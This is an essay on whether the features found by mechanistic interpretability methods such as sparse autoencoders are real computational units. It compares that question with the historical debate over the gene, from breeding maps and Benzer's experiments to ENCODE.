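# Are neural network features real units? Evidence from interpretability and lessons from the gene debate

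## Features and genes as proposed units, and what calling a unit real can mean

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the computation inside it. Most of their explanations rely on one unit, the feature. They report features for the colour red, Korean text and the Golden Gate Bridge, and they explain a network's behaviour by how such features act on one another. They disagree about whether features are parts of the computation that a good method discovers, or products of the method that are useful for summarising a network that works in some other way. Biologists and philosophers had a similar dispute about the gene, for which there is a century of evidence to draw on.

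### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation, and in a large language model it usually has thousands of entries.

A neuron is a single entry in that list, though researchers tend to reserve the word for layers where the individual entries matter to the computation. In many layers, a simple nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a layer has a privileged basis. Other parts of a network lack one, such as the residual stream in a transformer, the design behind current language models. The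 residual stream is a running total to which every layer adds its output. Rotating all the axes of that total, and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it, would give entirely different entries without changing what the model computes.

A direction is a fixed pattern across the entries of an activation. To measure how strongly a direction is present, a researcher multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. For the activation (2, 0, 3) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the reading is 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. The researcher can also change the activation by adding the direction to it, which gives (2.6, 0, 3.8) and raises the reading to 4.6. A neuron is a direction with a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else.

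Neural networks would be much easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one thing. Some neurons come close, such as the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

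### Superposition

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. A layer with a few thousand neurons could therefore hold far more features than it has neurons, and each neuron would take part in many unrelated features. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature produces faint readings on others. If most features are absent from most inputs, overlapping features are rarely active together, so interference stays low.

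Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce this arrangement. They made artificial inputs of five numbers, treated each number as a feature, and weighted the features' errors differently in training to make some more important than others. They trained a small network to compress the five numbers into two and then reconstruct all five, with a ReLU at the end. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

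The pentagon also shows how a network can tolerate interference. Neighbouring spokes are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 gives a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on each of the two spokes farther away. The ReLU removes the negative readings. Adding a small negative constant before the ReLU removes the 0.31 readings too, but also weakens the true signal. This method can fail when two features are active together, so the arrangement is worthwhile only for sparse features.

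Elhage and colleagues write that superposition is the "ground truth" for this network, not just a convenient interpretation. They can say so because they supplied the five features themselves. Nobody has a list of the features in a large language model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis.

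Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that is either on or off. Inputs come in four equally common kinds, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only on A, the network gets A right and must guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average error of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the network must guess between two words for every input, and the average error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two unrelated triggers, even though no extra features share the space.

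Superposition also assumes that features are directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. In its weak form, some concepts correspond to directions, so one can read a concept's strength off an activation and alter the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting the direction. In its strong form, all concepts do, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions and nothing else. One reason to expect linear representations is that a neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a direction in a single step. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form across many models and concepts. Their evidence against the strong form is that some representations depend on nonlinear transformations and some features are spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat linearity as an approximation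 that holds in some settings.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, a researcher has to pull them apart again. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries in a large learned list. The whole list is the dictionary. Each entry is a latent, which has its own direction and may or may not match a feature the model uses. In its standard form, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over a great many activations:

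L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ), where ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

In this formula, h is the activation and ĥ is the rebuilt version. The d's are the directions in the dictionary, each of length one, and there are m of them, usually more than the number of entries in h. Each z is the strength of one latent for this activation; the SAE computes it from h with a ReLU, so it is zero or positive. The list b is the same for every input. The first term of L adds up the squared differences between the entries of h and ĥ. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ.

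The penalty adds up the latents' strengths instead of counting the active ones because a count, though a more direct measure of sparsity, has no slope for the training procedure to follow. The directions must have length one because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by halving every z and doubling every d, with no gain in sparsity.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 1), b is zero, λ is 0.1, and the dictionary has four directions: d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d₂ = (1, 0, 0), d₃ = (0, 1, 0) and d₄ = (0, 0, 1). Three possible codes compare as follows.

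| Active latents | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Total L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ at 5 | (3, 4, 0) | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| d₁ at 5, d₄ at 1 | (3, 4, 1) | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| d₂ at 3, d₃ at 4, d₄ at 1 | (3, 4, 1) | 0 | 8 | 0.8 |

The code with d₁ and d₄ has the lowest L. (Reducing both strengths by 0.05 would lower L a little further, an effect known as shrinkage.) If the researcher raises λ to 3, the totals become 16, 18 and 24, and the code that ignores the third number has the lowest. At either setting, the last two codes reconstruct the activation perfectly and differ only in their penalty. The contents of a dictionary therefore depend partly on the network and partly on the researcher's preference for short codes.

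Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and found the latents much easier to describe than the neurons. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but has no term for how the model later uses an activation. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that meeting this objective doesn't establish that the SAE has recovered a structure that was already there.

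### Three senses of "feature"

Part of the disagreement over features arises because people use the word in different senses. In the most ambitious sense, a feature is a basic element of the network's algorithm. Finding features is then like decompiling software, in which an engineer recovers the original program's variables from machine code. This sense assumes that the network has a definite algorithm to recover. The secure examples of such algorithms come from small networks trained on artificial tasks such as arithmetic.

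Experimental work on language models mostly uses a looser definition, in which a feature is a salient property of the input that the model represents in a way researchers can manipulate, with sensible effects on behaviour. Barez and colleagues similarly define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. A property can meet this definition without being a variable in the network's own algorithm. For example, researchers may be able to steer a model with a "formal letter" direction even though the network computes with ten smaller properties that formal letters share.

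Finally, in theoretical work, a feature is often a variable that the researcher assumes. In the compression experiment, for example, the researchers defined the five numbers as features. Such results show how a network would store features if there were any.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that "feature" is hard to define. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then so do arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes properties that a network has learned but people don't know about, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps predict how a protein folds. They loosely defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

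All of these uses share a further ambiguity. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that "feature" sometimes names a thing inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes what that thing represents, such as a bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The sentence "the Golden Gate Bridge feature is real" could therefore mean that the bridge exists and some texts mention it, which nobody doubts, or that a network has one component for it, which is a separate question.

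### The strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a large enough catalogue of interpretable features would describe a network's whole computation. It follows from combining the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. Few researchers defend the strong feature hypothesis in those words, but proposals to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one depend on it. It also fits the suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones, in which case the catalogue would list the parts of the larger network.

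There are several reasons to doubt the strong form of linearity. The simplest is that many successful searches for linear features support only the weak form. Researchers looked for directions with clear meanings and found many, but this doesn't show how much of the computation relies on something other than such directions.

It is also unclear how finely a catalogue should divide features. "Bird" might be one feature, or one for each species, or one for each species in each pose. SAEs with larger dictionaries tend to split broad latents into narrower ones. At the limit, a dictionary could hold one latent for every activation in its training data, which would rebuild each activation perfectly with a single active latent but explain nothing. The three-number example shows how the training objective can favour narrow latents. Suppose that the first number represents an object's colour and the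 second its shape, and that later layers use the two separately. The direction d₁ then stands for one particular combination of colour and shape. Coding the first two numbers with d₁ incurs a strength penalty of 5, while coding them with separate colour and shape variables incurs a penalty of 7. A dictionary with room for all the common combinations can therefore score better than one that lists the variables the network actually uses.

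Other doubts concern what a catalogue of features would leave out. A program may contain a counter that tracks how often it has repeated a step. The counter is a legitimate variable, but it matches no property of the input or output, so someone who looks only at the texts that activate it may never work out what it does. Some of what a system can do may have no stored counterpart at all. A chess program can prefer one move because a search through thousands of continuations scored it higher, without storing that reason in any single place. Philosophers of mind call this tacit, as opposed to explicit, representation. Barez and colleagues cite a related argument that neural network features may sometimes emerge from the dynamics of circuits without being objects the network explicitly represents. Even where a latent for Arabic text exists, naming it does not explain how the network recognises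 Arabic, which could be by the alphabet alone or by grammar as well.

These arguments count heavily against completeness but much less against features themselves. A network could compute, in the full sense, with some features even if no catalogue of features described the whole network.

### Four claims behind the word "real"

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and they left the question open. It is more tractable when divided into at least four separate claims: that the information is present, that the description is right, that the model uses the information, and that the feature belongs to a canonical decomposition, meaning a single complete list of indivisible features that every sound method would find. Refusal is a good example because language models often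 decline harmful requests, and researchers have looked for the internal states behind this behavior.

The easiest claim to establish is that the information is present. If a simple classifier can tell from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, hold that this evidence supports no stronger claim. We would see the same evidence if an earlier layer encoded some other concept that affected both the activations and the refusal.

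Labeling a latent "refusal" is a prediction about when it will be active, and the prediction can fail. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected texts that activate the latent strongly. Tests on unseen texts give better support, and tests on near misses, which resemble the labeled concept but fall outside it, give better support still. For example, a latent for the model's own refusals should be inactive when a character in a novel refuses an offer of marriage. High scores are not enough by themselves, because automated explanations can score well even on random structure, as Joshi and colleagues note.

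In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding requires that a pattern of activations carry information about a property and that the system use that information to perform its task. The second requirement is harder to establish. The standard test is to intervene by changing the direction and observing the output. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, a successful test shows that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the refusal mechanism has been found. An artificial change may take effect along a route that the unmodified model never uses. This is a question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the unmodified model performs.

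Harding adds a third requirement, that the state could in principle misrepresent its input. Suppose a model labels the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state can represent "verb" when the word is a noun. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps similar conditions on information and use but drops this one, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The requirement is still useful for studying features, because it makes researchers specify what a mistake would look like.

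The claim of a canonical decomposition is the strongest, and neither good labels nor successful interventions establish it, because a different dictionary might do as well on both. Williams and colleagues question whether anyone should expect a single correct decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without deciding which level is the true one, and a neuroscientist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as one event or as the joint effect of many ion channels. On this view, the fact that latents split in larger dictionaries is a problem only for those who assumed a unique answer. The analogy is limited because cells and molecules fit together in a known way, while two different dictionaries for the same layer may not.

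The four claims are not strictly cumulative, since a model can use a direction that researchers have mislabelled, or not use one they have labelled correctly. Still, each claim needs much stronger evidence than the one before, and the main philosophical positions differ over how many of them to accept. Feature realism, the view that at least some features are units the network computes with, regardless of who looks or what method they use, requires the claim about use to hold for those features but does not require a canonical decomposition. Pluralism, the view that several different divisions of one system can be equally correct for different purposes, rejects a canonical decomposition but can accept the other three claims. An instrumentalist treats the unit as a device for prediction or control, and so needs only a label that predicts or an edit that works, whether or not the unit corresponds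 to a part of the network.

It is not clear that any direct test could show that features are real. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges this difficulty and turns to a classic argument for scientific realism, that a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it refers to did not exist. The argument has some force when a feature predicts effects that were not used to find it. It is weaker support for a single canonical list of features, because it would support two equally successful dictionaries equally.

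### Why compare features with genes

The gene also began as a proposed unit. Early in the twentieth century, geneticists crossed plants and animals, saw that many pairs of traits were inherited independently, and concluded that the hereditary material must contain independent elements. They did not know what these elements were or where they lay, but they could calculate which combinations of traits would appear in the next generation. Similarly, an SAE latent accounts for a pattern across many activations, but it may or may not pick out a part of the mechanism. Few published works compare genes and features, so the parallel is an inference that needs testing. It is worth testing because later biologists could check the proposed gene against quite different kinds of evidence, including the DNA sequence. Geneticists had to wait decades to learn what a gene consists of, whereas interpretability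 researchers with access to a model can read and change every number in it but are uncertain which groupings of those numbers count as units.

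## What experiments, genome sequences and surveys did to the gene as a unit

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909, before anyone knew what genes were made of, and he wanted a word that didn't commit its users to a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, he derived it from "pangene", Hugo de Vries's name for a hypothetical hereditary unit, and meant only that "something" in the reproductive cells helps to determine a property of the developing organism. Over the next fifty years, geneticists worked out where genes are located, roughly how large they are and what they are made of. Sequencing then made their boundaries much harder to draw.

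### Breeding experiments

Johannsen wanted a separate word because an organism's appearance is a poor guide to what it passes on. He had selected large and small seeds from self-fertilised beans and concluded that some differences came from the environment and others were stable across generations. He called the organism's visible traits the phenotype and its inherited constitution the genotype. Nobody could observe a genotype directly, so a geneticist could identify a gene only when organisms that differed in one inherited factor also differed in some trait.

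Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students worked out the order of these factors along chromosomes. From 1910 they crossed mutant fruit flies and found that some traits were inherited together more often than chance would allow, though not always. Morgan explained this pattern by crossing over, in which an animal's two copies of a chromosome line up and can exchange segments when it makes eggs or sperm. The farther apart two genes are, the more likely an exchange is to fall between them, so the frequency of new combinations measures the distance between the genes.

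In an invented example of the calculation, a female fly has one chromosome for a grey body and long wings, and another for a black body and short wings. Black and short are recessive, so they appear only when both copies of the chromosome carry them. The experimenter mates her with a black, short-winged male, so that each offspring's appearance shows what the egg carried. Of 1,000 offspring, 412 are grey with long wings, 408 are black with short wings, 92 are grey with short wings and 88 are black with long wings. The last two groups, which have new combinations, make up 180 of the 1,000, or 18%, so the two genes are 18 map units apart.

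Now suppose that further crosses place an eye-colour gene 8 units from the body-colour gene and 11 units from the wing gene. The eye-colour gene must lie between the other two, because only that order makes the short distances add up to roughly the 18 units between them. The sum is 19 instead of 18 because a few flies had two exchanges, one on each side of the eye-colour gene. Each of these flies counts once towards each short distance but not towards the long one, because its body-colour and wing genes are back in their original combination. Five such flies in a thousand would explain the discrepancy, since 80 + 110 − 10 = 180.

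Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant made the first genetic map in 1913, using counts of offspring to estimate the distances between genes. These distances added up along a line for one gene after another, which the counting method did not guarantee. The map was therefore evidence about the hereditary material as well as a convenient way to record crosses.

Morgan was noncommittal about what the map described. Griffiths and Stotz, in *Genes in the Postgenomic Era*, quote his Nobel address, in which he said that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were "real or purely fictitious", and that the answer made no difference to their experiments. Griffiths and Stotz argue that the gene had two identities in this period, as a postulated physical unit and, in daily work, as a variable for predicting the offspring's traits from the parents'. The statistician R. A. Fisher took the predictive use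 furthest. In 1918 he showed how to treat a continuously varying trait such as height as the sum of small, equal contributions from a large number of genes, none of which anyone had identified.

Geneticists usually assumed the theory of the gene and asked what else must be true for their crosses to fit it. When a trait failed to appear in an organism that should have had it, they could say that the gene had low "penetrance". Griffiths and Stotz call such terms fudge factors. Breeding data could hardly refute the theory while researchers were using the theory to interpret the data. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise a similar worry, since they are built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions.

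### The material gene and Goldschmidt's dissent

Hermann Muller, who had worked with Morgan, thought the physical nature of the gene mattered a great deal. A gene had to copy itself, or there would be no heredity. It also had to help make substances unlike itself, or it could have no effect on the body. He was most interested in a gene's ability to change and then copy the change. In 1927 he reported that X-rays cause mutations, which suggested that a gene was an individual thing that radiation could hit.

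Researchers then used radiation to estimate a gene's physical size, which breeding experiments could not do. Suppose that a dose produces D hits per unit of volume, scattered at random, and that a gene occupies a volume v. If D × v is small, the chance of hitting the gene is about D × v. A researcher who knows D and measures how often the gene mutates can solve for v. The estimate is rough, because it assumes that every hit inside the gene causes a mutation and no hit outside does.

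Microscopes provided a second line of evidence. The salivary glands of fruit flies contain giant chromosomes with visible bands, and by the 1930s researchers could match these bands to positions on the breeding maps. When a breeding map showed genes in an unusual order, the bands often showed that a segment of the chromosome had flipped or moved. Geneticists could now identify a gene by its place on the chromosome as well as by the difference it made to the organism.

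The two ways did not always agree. Some genes had a different effect after moving to a new place on the chromosome, though nothing suggested that the genes themselves had changed. The geneticist Richard Goldschmidt used this "position effect" to attack the idea of separate genes. His colleagues distinguished between a mutation, which changes a gene, and a position effect, which changes its surroundings. Goldschmidt held that both were changes in the structure of the chromosome and differed mainly in size. He thought the chromosome worked as a continuous whole with structure at several levels, and that dividing it into particles was a mistake.

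Other geneticists rejected Goldschmidt's proposal, although the data of the time did not directly show that the chromosome consisted of discrete units. They had a good practical reason, since the theory of separate genes organised the results of many successful crosses and Goldschmidt offered nothing comparable. But he could raise his objection only because geneticists had a way to locate genes without relying entirely on their effects.

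### How Benzer split the gene

According to the geneticist Portin, the classical gene was the smallest indivisible unit of transmission, recombination, mutation and function. In the late 1950s Seymour Benzer showed that these units were not all the same by combining two tests on viruses that infect bacteria.

Geneticists use the complementation test to find out whether two mutations damage the same functional unit. They usually breed an organism with one mutation on one copy of a chromosome and the other on the other copy. If the mutations are in different genes, each chromosome supplies the working gene that the other lacks, and the organism is normal. If they are in the same gene, neither chromosome has a working copy, and the organism has the mutant trait. As a control, they put both mutations on one chromosome, opposite a chromosome with neither. That organism should be normal. If it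 isn't, at least one mutation has an effect even beside a working copy, and the test is uninformative. Biologists call the control arrangement *cis* and the other *trans*.

Benzer used mutants of the virus T4 that could multiply in strain B of the bacterium *E. coli* but not in strain K. He infected K with two different mutants at once, so that two viruses in one cell took the place of two chromosomes. If they multiplied, each was supplying something that the other lacked. The mutants fell into two groups. Each mutant could help any member of the other group but no member of its own, so by this test there were two functional units.

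He then looked for recombination inside a unit. He let two mutants from the same group infect strain B, where both could multiply and exchange DNA, and spread their offspring on strain K. An offspring could grow there only if an exchange between the two mutation sites had combined undamaged parts of the two parents' DNA into a normal sequence. On average, such exchanges produce as many viruses with both mutations as normal ones, but the double mutants cannot grow on K. If 500 of 10 million offspring grow on K, there are therefore about 1,000 recombinants in total, or 0.01%. At that rate, a geneticist working with fruit flies would have to inspect about 20,000 offspring, on average, to find a normal one.

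The results showed that a functional unit contains many sites in a line. Each site can mutate independently, and recombination can separate the sites. Benzer proposed three words to replace "gene". The cistron, named after the *cis-trans* test, is the unit of function. The recon is the smallest unit that recombination can exchange, and the muton is the smallest unit whose alteration causes a mutation. A cistron is a long series of nucleotides, the chemical units that make up DNA, while the recon and the muton are each a single nucleotide.

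Benzer's experiments showed that the supposedly indivisible gene was divisible, which biologists could have taken as support for Goldschmidt. Instead, they kept the word "gene" for the cistron and largely forgot the other two terms. Griffiths and Stotz attribute this partly to the model of DNA that James Watson and Francis Crick had published in 1953, which gave the cistron an obvious physical counterpart, a stretch of DNA that specifies one product. George Beadle and Edward Tatum's earlier work on bread mould had suggested that each gene was responsible for one enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction in the cell.

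Benzer's result suggests, though only by analogy, that the smallest direction a researcher can use to read a concept from an activation may not be the smallest one that changes the model's behaviour. If the two differed, researchers might usefully specify which one "feature" refers to, as biologists did with the cistron.

### Split, shared and scattered genes

By the late 1960s the gene again looked like a secure unit. A cell copies a segment of DNA into RNA (transcription) and then uses the RNA to build a protein (translation). It reads the RNA in groups of three letters called codons, most of which specify one of the protein's building blocks. An open reading frame is a sequence that begins with a start codon and ends with a stop codon. The gene that had explained patterns of inheritance now seemed to be a recognisable stretch of DNA.

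Much of the early molecular evidence came from bacteria and their viruses, but in 1977 researchers found that genes in more complex cells are often split. Segments called exons, which usually contain the code for the protein, alternate with segments called introns. The cell transcribes both, then splices the transcript by cutting out the introns and joining the exons. In alternative splicing, it joins different selections of exons from the same transcript, so a single place in the genome can often supply several proteins. Cells can also begin transcribing a gene at different points. Biologists count the human gene for dystrophin, a muscle protein, as one gene, although it has at least seven starting points that operate in different tissues and give proteins of very different sizes.

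Genes can also overlap. The codons in a sequence depend on where reading begins, so CATGAC gives CAT and GAC from the first letter but ATG from the second. Two transcripts of the human tumour-suppressor gene CDKN2A come partly from the same DNA, but cells read that stretch in different frames and produce unrelated proteins. Other genes lie inside an intron of another gene or on the opposite strand of the same DNA.

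The DNA that encodes a gene product is not always in one place. In trans-splicing, a cell joins RNA from two separate transcripts, which may come from different chromosomes. Many genes also depend on distant regulatory DNA, such as enhancers, which can increase a gene's transcription from thousands of letters away. Human cells have a cluster of five related genes for parts of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. One control region at the end of the cluster regulates when each gene is active, from the embryo to the adult. If a gene includes all the DNA it needs to work, this region belongs to all five genes, but researchers generally treat it as part of none of them.

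The biologist Thomas Fogle collected many such cases for a chapter in *The Concept of the Gene in Development and Evolution* (2000), edited by Beurton, Falk and Rheinberger. He concluded that biologists identify genes by comparing new cases with familiar genes, not by applying a definition. They count something as a gene if it shares enough of the usual properties, and they weight those properties differently from case to case. Biologists count a silkworm gene as one gene even though the cell cuts its protein into five working parts, because the cutting happens after translation. Some textbooks would count several genes if splicing produced a similar range of products.

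Fogle's best example is a pair of systems in which biologists count genes differently. In nematode worms, cells join a short piece of RNA from one site to a longer coding RNA from another. Investigators treat the short piece as an aid to translating the longer one and do not count its site as a separate gene in the system. Bacteria dispose of faulty proteins in a somewhat similar way. An RNA from one site joins in the translation of a damaged message from another and adds a tag that marks the protein for destruction. Here investigators count two genes. Fogle sees nothing in the structure of the two systems that requires different counts. He attributes the difference to how important investigators think the smaller RNA is to the cell as a whole.

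This is good evidence that biologists have no strict definition of a gene. It is weaker evidence that the underlying divisions are arbitrary, since people classify inconsistently in many subjects where real differences exist. Ten years earlier, in *Are Genes Units of Inheritance?*, Fogle had proposed that biologists stop treating the gene as a unit and describe it as a set of domains, which are stretches of DNA with particular roles. Biologists could then still describe an exon or an enhancer even if they couldn't agree on where the gene ended.

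### ENCODE and the word "functional"

ENCODE, a large collaboration to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, added to these difficulties in 2007 with a pilot study of 1% of the genome. *What is a gene, post-ENCODE?* (Gerstein et al., 2007) is the best-known discussion of what the results meant for the gene concept. Cells appeared to transcribe most of the DNA in the regions studied, and only about half of the RNA that remained after splicing came from known genes. Of 399 well-known protein-coding sites examined in 12 tissues, more than half had a previously unrecorded starting point for transcription, upstream of the known one, in at least one tissue. Some of these starting points were more than 100,000 letters away, and some belonged to a different gene. A few transcripts ran across several genes.

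Grouping all overlapping transcripts together, as some earlier definitions required, would merge many genes that biologists had always counted separately. Gerstein and colleagues therefore proposed defining a gene as "a union of genomic sequences encoding a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products". To apply this definition, a biologist traces each final product, either a protein or a working RNA, back to the DNA segments that encode it. Proteins whose segments overlap belong to the same gene, and the biologist groups RNA products separately. The definition excludes regulatory regions, and it excludes introns unless they encode a product of their own.

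Gerstein and colleagues called their definition tentative, and they chose it partly for convenience. They wanted one simple idea that kept existing genes as genes, applied to every organism, and let biologists count the results. These requirements are sensible for a database, but they aren't evidence that the resulting groups are divisions in how the cell works.

On his blog Sandwalk (2007), the biochemist Laurence Moran doubted that the new findings called for a revolution. He defended an older definition, which he described as widely shared among biochemists and molecular biologists, in which a gene is "a DNA sequence that is transcribed to produce a functional product". This definition includes introns, because cells transcribe them, whereas the newer 2007 definition mostly excludes them. Both definitions contain the word "functional", so any disagreement over what counts as a function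 affects both.

Transcription alone is a poor test of function. Gerstein and colleagues acknowledged that a transcript might be a by-product of some other process, such as opening up the DNA so that proteins can reach it. They also warned that the amount of transcription detected depends heavily on the threshold researchers choose. Comparisons between species give a different kind of evidence, because mutations accumulate freely in DNA that does nothing useful, while natural selection removes many of them from DNA that an organism needs. By this measure, about 5% of the human genome was under selection, though exons made up only 1.2% of the genome. Within the regions that ENCODE studied, about 40% of the letters under selection were in protein-coding genes, another 20% were in known regulatory regions, and the remaining 40% had no known role.

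The dispute became much sharper in 2012, when the ENCODE consortium assigned biochemical functions to about 80% of the genome. The consortium counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it took part in a reproducible biochemical event, such as transcription or the attachment of a protein. The evolutionary biologist Dan Graur and his colleagues objected in 2013 that this confused what DNA does with what it is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. They defined a function as an effect that natural selection has preserved, and no more than about a tenth of the genome showed signs of such selection. Members of the consortium replied in 2014 that biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence capture different things, and that each has limits. For instance, selection can be hard to detect in DNA that changes quickly or matters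 in only one species.

Graur's side had the better argument against the 80% figure as an estimate of useful DNA, because an activity can be reproducible and still make no difference to the organism. Neural network features raise the same problem. It is easy to find a reproducible pattern in a network and much harder to show that the network depends on it. Biologists can detect selection using a long record of changes across many species, but this method is hard to apply to networks. Training does favour computations that reduce a network's errors, but researchers rarely have a comparable record to study.

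### Counting the genes in one stretch of DNA

A hypothetical stretch of DNA shows how much depends on the definition of a gene. It has two transcribed regions and an enhancer, R, that both regions need.

The first region has three coding segments, A, B and C. The cell can join A to B, which gives protein 1, or A to C, which gives protein 2, a slightly different version of protein 1. It can also read the joined A and B in a different frame by starting at a different letter, which gives protein 3, unrelated to the other two. An intron in this region contains a segment, X, that the cell processes into a working RNA. The second region has two coding segments, D and E. The cell keeps one or the other, making either protein 4 from D or the unrelated protein 5 from E.

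Fogle's chapter discusses several ways biologists have counted genes. The table uses four of them, extended to cover RNA products where necessary, plus the 2007 definition.

| How to count | Genes in the stretch | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One gene for each transcribed region | The first region; the second region | 2 |
| The 2007 definition | A, B and C together; D; E; X | 4 |
| Similar products from one region share a gene, and very different products do not | Proteins 1 and 2 together; protein 3; protein 4; protein 5; the RNA from X | 5 |
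| One gene for each product | Proteins 1 to 5; the RNA from X | 6 |
| All the DNA needed to make a product, including regulatory regions | Six overlapping genes, all of which contain R | 6, or 1 if overlapping genes must merge |

The 2007 definition groups proteins 1 and 3 under one gene because Gerstein and colleagues chose to compare DNA, and the two proteins share segments A and B. Comparing the finished proteins would give protein 3 its own gene, because it has nothing in common with protein 1. Gerstein and colleagues point out that a single mutation in the shared DNA could affect both proteins, which is a reasonable argument for keeping them together. The same argument supports including R, since a mutation there could affect every product in the stretch.

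Benzer's complementation test does not settle the matter either. If one chromosome has a damaging mutation in B and the other has one in C, the first still makes protein 2 and the second still makes proteins 1 and 3. The organism has all three proteins, so the test puts B and C in different units. If the mutations are instead in A and B, the chromosome with the A mutation makes none of the proteins and the other makes only protein 2. Proteins 1 and 3 are missing, so the test puts A and B in the same unit. By the same reasoning, A and C are in the same unit. No division into separate units fits all three results, because A belongs with both B and C, but B and C do not belong together.

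Someone working from breeding experiments might count R as another gene. A harmful change in R would be inherited like any other and would map to R's own position, even though R encodes no product. Griffiths and Stotz point out that real regulatory regions can behave like genes in crosses. A report that researchers have located "a gene for" some condition may therefore be correct about the location even if there is no molecular gene there.

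People who count these genes differently can agree on every letter of the sequence, every transcript and every product, and on what would happen if a given segment were damaged. They disagree about how to group the segments. Some groupings are still better than others. Grouping A with E would be useless for almost every purpose, because no product needs both.

Real gene counts require the same kind of decision. In 2000 Fogle reported estimates of 60,000 to 80,000 human genes and predicted that no exact count would be possible without an agreed convention. By 2007 the usual figure was about 21,000 protein-coding genes. Better data must explain much of the drop, but the newer figure also depends on a convention. The organisers of a betting pool among biologists on the number of human genes had to write a rule that alternatively spliced transcripts all belong to one gene, even if their proteins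 differ. The count announced in 2003 covered only protein-coding genes, because biologists knew too little about the genes for RNA.

Having the complete sequence thus did not settle how many genes there were. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position because they can read every number in a network. If the parallel holds, they will not be able to determine how many features a layer has from more complete data alone. They would also need a rule for when two SAE latents count as one feature, and a reason to prefer that rule.

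### Asking biologists what they mean

By 1966 the historian Elof Carlson had listed sixteen things that people had taken the gene to be, from an undefined unit to a segment of nucleic acid. Kitcher's *Genes* (1982) opens with that list. Such lists come from published work, where biologists tend to write down definitions only when they are arguing about them. Karola Stotz, Paul Griffiths and Rob Knight instead asked working biologists directly, using a questionnaire.

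Their main hypothesis was that biologists in different fields think of genes differently. The philosopher Lenny Moss distinguishes a "Gene-P", which is identified by its effect on the phenotype, whatever DNA is responsible, from a "Gene-D", which is identified by its sequence, whatever its effect. A "gene for blue eyes" is a Gene-P, because several different changes in DNA can prevent an eye from making brown pigment. A sequence that encodes a known protein is a Gene-D, and that protein may contribute to many traits.

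The study took place at the University of Sydney in 1999 and 2000. A draft of the questionnaire in *Representing the role of genes in development* (Stotz, 1999) included questions on each person's field, degrees, age and gender. The fields ranged from genetics, development and evolution to ecology, agriculture and veterinary science. For the first five questions about genes, respondents were to mark every answer they agreed with and then choose the best one. This design is sensible because a biologist may accept several descriptions of a gene and still prefer one, and a single forced choice would overstate their commitment to it.

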